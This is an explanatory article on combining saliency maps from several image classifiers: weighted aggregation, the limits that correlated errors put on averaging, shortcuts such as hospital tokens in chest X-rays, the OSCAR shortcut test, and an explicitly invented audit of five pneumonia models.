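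Xu and colleagues define the "predictions" measure as the share of predictions that change, but they prefer low values, which fits the share that stays the same. On that measure, even the filtered votes did not beat the best single method on ImageNet, though they did on the skin images.

The filter keeps only as many of the top-ranked methods as are needed for the rankings to fit the assumed noise model. It improved all four voting rules on both performance measures, but some of the improvement may come from discarding poor maps from lower-ranked methods, whether or not the noise model is right. Voting among the same number of top methods whose rankings do not fit the model would help separate this effect from any benefit of fitting the model.

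In one experiment, Xu and colleagues split the data into subsets with no images in common, trained a model on each and combined the explanations. This made no meaningful difference compared with training all the models on the same data, though the paper only summarises the result. The experiment tested whether the models need independent training data, so it does not establish that the combined map beats the best model's map.

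### Learning the weights

A plain average gives a poor map as much weight as a good one. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, instead calculate separate weights for every image. If φ_i is the map from method i, the combined map is

φ = Σ_i w_i × φ_i, where every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1

To make the map more faithful, they choose the weights that minimise a measure called infidelity:

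E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here f is the network's output, x is the image and I is a random change to it. The product I · φ is the fall in output that the map φ predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. The researchers test 50 random changes, each replacing some pixels with blurred values, then use a standard solver to find the best weights.

This can succeed where a plain average fails. Suppose removing region A lowers the output by 3 and removing region B lowers it by 1. One method gives the regions scores of 3.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 1 and 3. The mean squared error is 0.25 for the first map and 4 for the second. Their plain average is (2.25, 1.75), with an error of 0.56, which is worse than the first map alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give (3, 1), which matches the actual drops exactly.

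Because the solver can put all the weight on one method, the combination cannot do worse than the best single map on the random changes used to choose the weights. Decker and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected gap between their weights and the best possible ones. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of changes, so four times as many changes halve it. The researchers then tested the weights on 200 new changes per image. The table shows the infidelity (lower is better) for five networks, including two vision transformers, DeiT and Swin.

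| Network | Best of seven methods | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

On every network, the learned weights performed better than the best single method, and the plain average performed worse. The plain average did especially badly on DeiT, where the seven methods' quality scores varied widely, from 0.385 to 0.568.

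The advantage held only partly on a different test, ROAD, which fills in the highest-scoring pixels from their neighbours. When the researchers removed 10% of the pixels from images given to ResNet18, weights chosen only for low infidelity did worse than guided backpropagation, but weights chosen for both low infidelity and stability under small changes to the image did better than every individual method. Choosing weights for stability alone would be risky, since a map that never changes is perfectly stable. Guided backpropagation, which barely depends on the layers that determine the class, was the most stable individual method on three of the five networks in that experiment.

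The best weights varied so much between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, that a user would have to recalculate them for each image. The same calculation could combine maps from different models, but the user would have to choose which output f represents, and the committee's average logit is a natural choice. The resulting map would describe the committee's joint output and could give little weight to a model that recognises the object by an unusual but informative feature.

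The final table compares the main results by what the researchers combined and whether the combination beat its best member.

| Study | Maps combined | Measure | Better than the best member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 85 networks | Overlap with birds | Yes |
| Chest X-ray study | 10 checkpoints | Overlap with findings | Yes, for all ten |
| Pazzani and colleagues | Up to 11 networks | Match with marked parts | Compared only with the average member or a separate network |
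| *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* | 7 methods, one network | Insertion and deletion | Plain average: yes on insertion, no on deletion |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 methods, one network | Performance on covered ImageNet images | Plain average: no; filtered votes: yes |
| Decker and colleagues | 7 methods, one network | Infidelity | Plain average: no; learned weights: yes |

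## When models agree on the wrong region

Averaging the saliency maps of several models removes only the errors that the models do not share. If every model's map highlights a hospital marker on an X-ray, the averaged map highlights it too. Sometimes the maps are wrong and the models do not use the marker, but sometimes the maps are accurate and the models do rely on it. Adding more models of the same kind does not help in either case.

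### How much averaging can remove

Suppose each map's score at some pixel has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two maps have correlation r. The variance of the mean of m maps is the sum of m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of r × s², divided by m²:

variance of the mean = s² × (r + (1 − r)/m)

The table gives this variance as a multiple of s².

| Correlation | 1 model | 5 models | 15 models | 85 models |
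|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| r = 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| r = 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average never falls below 0.5 s², so averaging any number of them does no better than averaging two independent models. Li and colleagues found that the combined maps from 15 networks overlapped birds almost as well as those from 85. That could also happen if the networks' errors were strongly correlated, since adding the other 70 networks would then remove little more error.

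A bias that all the members share does not appear in the formula, and adding models does not reduce it. The disagreement map shows neither this bias nor the shared part of the random errors. With r = 0.5 and 15 models, a user who treats the members as independent and estimates the variance of the mean from their disagreement would get 0.03 s², but the true value is 0.53 s².

### Errors and shortcuts that models share

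Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how often two classifiers fail on the same images. Two classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ are both right or both wrong by chance on a share c_exp of the images:

c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency, κ, corrects the observed share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong for chance, in the same way as Fleiss' kappa. If both classifiers are 80% accurate, the share expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.68. If the observed share is 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

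In one study, researchers tested 16 ImageNet networks on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were. The highest consistency, 0.793, was between a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-18, which have different designs and depths. The researchers say that an ensemble of such networks may therefore help less than one would like.

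Two networks can fail on the same image for different reasons, so a high κ does not prove that they use the same regions. κ also does not measure whether the networks gave the same wrong answer. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a later variant that compares the predicted classes.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) also found shared errors in newer designs. It tested ten architectures that label each pixel of a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths. Their accuracy varied far more than that of retrained copies of one architecture, yet all ten mislabeled the same 1,779 pixels in one training run, and 1,156 of these in each of five runs. Almost all the shared errors were in two classes, so a committee could be reliable for most classes and badly wrong for a few.

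People make different mistakes from image classifiers. *LAION-C* (2025) found an error consistency of only 0.15 to 0.45 between people and recent vision models. A person who inspects a consensus map may therefore notice an error that another network would repeat.

Many shared shortcuts come from the training data. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for features that can trigger a class when the object is absent. About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs clearly show a bird feeder, and several networks label a feeder "hummingbird" even when the only animal on it is a bee. The researchers split each class's logit in a robust ResNet50 into components, and a person spent about 13 hours in total inspecting ten components per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 such features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

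For each of 100 of these features, they collected 75 photographs that show the feature without the object. They then measured how well a network's class probability separates these photographs from real examples of the class, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

| Network | Trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes only | Trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
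| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

The extra data mattered more than switching from a convolutional network to a transformer. One reason is that ImageNet-21k has a separate class for bird feeders, so a network trained on it has to tell them apart from hummingbirds. Networks trained on billions of web images did no better, at 0.879 and 0.912. Each test photograph was chosen because at least two of four reference networks misclassified it, so the scores don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary photographs.

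### The hospital markers

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH test X-rays only by the hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861.

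To test whether networks exploit this difference, the researchers sampled training sets that had the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better on images from the hospitals they were trained on and worse on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut.

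The well-known heatmaps that highlight a metal token in the corner of the X-ray are less direct evidence, because they come from a network trained to recognise the hospital, not pneumonia. That network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, and it did not need the token. On average, 36 of the 49 cells in its final grid were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image as coming from NIH with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia classifier could use cues spread across the image in this way without producing a bright spot in any map, and covering the token would not remove them.

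Later studies found the same problem with other diseases and networks. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that COVID-19 classifiers were accurate on X-rays from sources used in training and poor on X-rays from other sources. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), every architecture did well on the dataset it was trained on and consistently poorly on others. The paper attributes this more to the datasets than to the design of the networks. Five architectures trained on one hospital's X-rays may therefore agree on a region for reasons unrelated to the disease.

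### Whether maps reveal an unsuspected shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images and checked whether saliency maps exposed them. The shortcuts were a striped pattern, a blurred background, and a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, the researchers added it to images of other classes and measured the share that the model then assigned to the shortcut's class. They called a model "spurious" if the share was above 85% and "normal" if it was below 10% for every shortcut and class.

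The table shows structural similarities for the hospital tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

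The first row shows that a user who already suspects a visible shortcut can confirm it by looking at the maps for tagged images. But the second row is only slightly lower, so the maps also highlighted the tag for models that did not rely on it. A consensus of several normal models could repeat this false alarm, since the tag is conspicuous to all of them. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of watermarks and image lightness, similarly concludes that explanations depend on how salient a feature is, not how informative it is.

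The third row describes a user who sees only untagged images. Three of the methods produced considerably different maps for the two models, but ordinary retraining also changes maps, and nothing in the picture would make the user think of a tag. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For spurious models, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had heard about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group with a median of 2 had heard about possible shortcuts and used a different technique, which tests whether a model responds to a concept the user names.

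*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". In images without the square, the brightest point still fell in that corner in 92% of Grad-CAM maps and 56% of gradient maps. This suggests that users could detect a shortcut that is always in the same place, because it can leave a trace even in images without it, but they would still have to wonder why an empty corner is bright. Looking at many images helps because, as Hinns and Martens point out, a shortcut may not show up in every map.

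### Comparing models that should differ

Suppose five networks trained on the same biased X-rays each give the lungs a score of 0.5 and the marker 0.4. Averaging their maps leaves these scores unchanged. If a network trained on balanced data gives the lungs 0.5 and the marker 0.1, subtracting its map from the average leaves 0 for the lungs and 0.3 for the marker. Subtraction removes what the two kinds of network have in common, which averaging would keep.

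Subtracting one saliency map from another cancels the errors they share. If each map has error variance s² and their errors have correlation r, the difference has error variance 2 × s² × (1 − r), which is s² when r is 0.5 and 0.2 s² when r is 0.9. A high correlation therefore makes a comparison between maps more precise, although it limits how much averaging them reduces error.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* turns this idea into a four-step test called OSCAR, which uses three models. The first is the model under audit. The second does the same task but learns from data balanced for a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. The third predicts the attribute itself.

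1. Compute a map of every test image for each model.
2. Divide the maps into regions and rank the regions within each map.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Correlate the audited model's ranking with the attribute model's, after removing what the balanced model's ranking explains.

Suppose the audited model's ranking correlates at 0.8 with the attribute model's and at 0.5 with the balanced model's, and the last two correlate at 0.4. The result of the fourth step, called a partial correlation, is

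(0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4) / √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.4²)) = 0.76

The two models then rank regions alike for reasons that the ordinary task does not explain.

In one experiment, the audited network learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 celebrity photographs, in which only 25 of the blond people were men and only 25 of the people without blond hair were women. In other experiments, the training data linked sex to fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and to Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. They fell as the researchers added more examples of the rare combinations, to below zero for the photographs and towards zero for the X-rays.

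The researchers then weakened the suspicious regions inside the network and strengthened the task-related ones. For a ResNet50 on the celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shifting the same weights to other places left it at 21.1% on average. On X-rays, it rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and for an InceptionV3 it fell slightly. One plausible reason is that the signs of disease appear in a different place in each X-ray.

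The test needs aligned images and a named attribute. It can locate a shortcut involving sex even if people cannot see it, but it will not find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. If the balanced model uses the same unnamed shortcut, the comparison removes it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for several groups of shortcuts and maps the shortcut and the task separately. It warns that a region that counts against the shortcut score does not necessarily support the task.

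### When two valid strategies are averaged

A plain average, like the earlier Borda count, can also produce a wrong region even when all the models are right. Suppose half the committee recognises a bird by its beak and the other half by its breast. Coarse maps spread some of the score to the neck in between, so the average can highlight the neck.

| | Beak | Neck | Breast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the committee | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
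| Second half of the committee | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The neck is the brightest part of the consensus map, although it isn't the region that any single model relies on most. Adding more models would only make this result more stable.

As before, the remedy is to group similar maps and average each group separately. In the example, the cosine similarity is 1 within each half and 0.26 between them, so the two groups are obvious. With real maps the groups are less clear, and clustering algorithms can return groups even when the differences are only noise. One check is to group the models using half of the images and see whether models in the same group also have similar maps on the other half.

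Grouping also helps find shortcuts. If four models rely on a marker and one relies on the lungs, the average mostly shows the marker, but the fifth model's map shows that the task may be possible without the marker.

### Choosing a committee

The easiest way to vary a committee is to use different architectures. This sometimes helps. In the OSCAR experiments, a ResNet50 appeared to use a diffuse shortcut in X-rays, while an InceptionV3 seemed to use a more local one. But the evidence on shared errors and ImageNet features suggests that varying the training data matters more.

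Pooling more data can create shortcuts, as it did in the pneumonia study, which combined X-rays from two hospitals with different rates of disease. It is safer to train each member on a different hospital's X-rays, so that no member can use differences between hospitals to predict pneumonia. Shortcuts within a hospital would remain. At Mount Sinai, for example, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department, and Zech and colleagues trained a network that identified with 100% accuracy which of the two an X-ray came from.

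A committee can also vary in training objective, for example by including networks that learned from image captions or unlabelled images. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how many of an image's 50 nearest neighbours such models share in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*. A small network could predict this number from one model's internal representation, and its predictions had correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 with the measured values. A user might run the full committee only on images with low predicted overlap, though the study compared representations, not saliency maps.

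Some researchers train the members to have dissimilar maps. Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022), in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, penalise similar gradient maps during training. Attacks designed to fool one member then transferred less well to the others. Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, use Grad-CAM maps and minimise

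average classification loss + λ × average cosine similarity between members' maps

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The maps did become less similar than those of ordinary ensembles. The table shows what happened to the errors of ensembles of five networks.

| Images | Correlation of members' errors, ordinary | Correlation, diversified | Ensemble error, ordinary | Ensemble error, diversified |
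|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.589 | 0.593 | 3.93% | 3.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.629 | 0.614 | 19.05% | 18.67% |
| ImageNet | 0.937 | 0.938 | 24.84% | 24.80% |

The members' errors remained almost as correlated as before, so dissimilar maps are not evidence of independent models. The clearest benefit was in recognising images unlike the training data. On ImageNet, the AUC for the most different images rose from 0.827 to 0.860.

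When a committee is trained with a penalty for relying on the same regions, disagreement between its members' maps is partly a result of that penalty, so it is less informative about the image. A region that all the members still highlight is more interesting, because they kept using it despite the penalty.

### A constructed audit of five X-ray models

In an invented example, five networks detect pneumonia. Models A to D were trained on pooled X-rays from two hospitals, one of which has a higher rate of pneumonia and places a metal token in the corner of its X-rays. Model E was trained on a sample in which both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. The consensus map highlights the corner with the token.

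The auditor takes 200 X-rays that all five models label "pneumonia", fills in the highlighted region from the surrounding pixels, and records how far each model's logit falls. For comparison, the auditor does the same with 20 random regions of equal size and shape and averages the results.

| Model | Drop, consensus region | Drop, random regions | AUC, original hospitals | AUC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
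| A | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| C | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| D | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

On average, covering the consensus region lowers the logit by 1.70, compared with 0.24 for random regions. The consensus map is therefore a good guide to what most of the committee uses. Model E's logit barely changes, which can't be seen from the average, so the auditor should report each model separately. Masking has the weaknesses described earlier, and even a perfect masking test could not show whether the region has anything to do with pneumonia.

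On the new hospital's X-rays, which have no token, AUC drops by 0.15 to 0.21 for models A to D but by only 0.02 for model E. Model E looked like the worst of the five when judged only on the original hospitals' images.

A fall in AUC could have other causes, such as different patients or labelling rules. To check, the auditor pastes the token onto 100 healthy X-rays from the new hospital that all five models had classified correctly. Models A to D now each label 55 to 70 of them "pneumonia", and model E labels 4. Only the token has changed, so it must have caused these errors. The next step would be to retrain models A to D on balanced data and compute a new consensus map.

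Real outside tests are often less clear. Zech and colleagues had only 39 pneumonia cases from Indiana, so the 95% confidence interval for their AUC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. The outside test set in one task of *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) had 79 images and differed from the internal set in disease mix and in how the images were made. Even if the token had made no difference in the constructed audit, the models could still have used a diffuse shortcut, which the auditor would have needed the new hospital's X-rays to notice.
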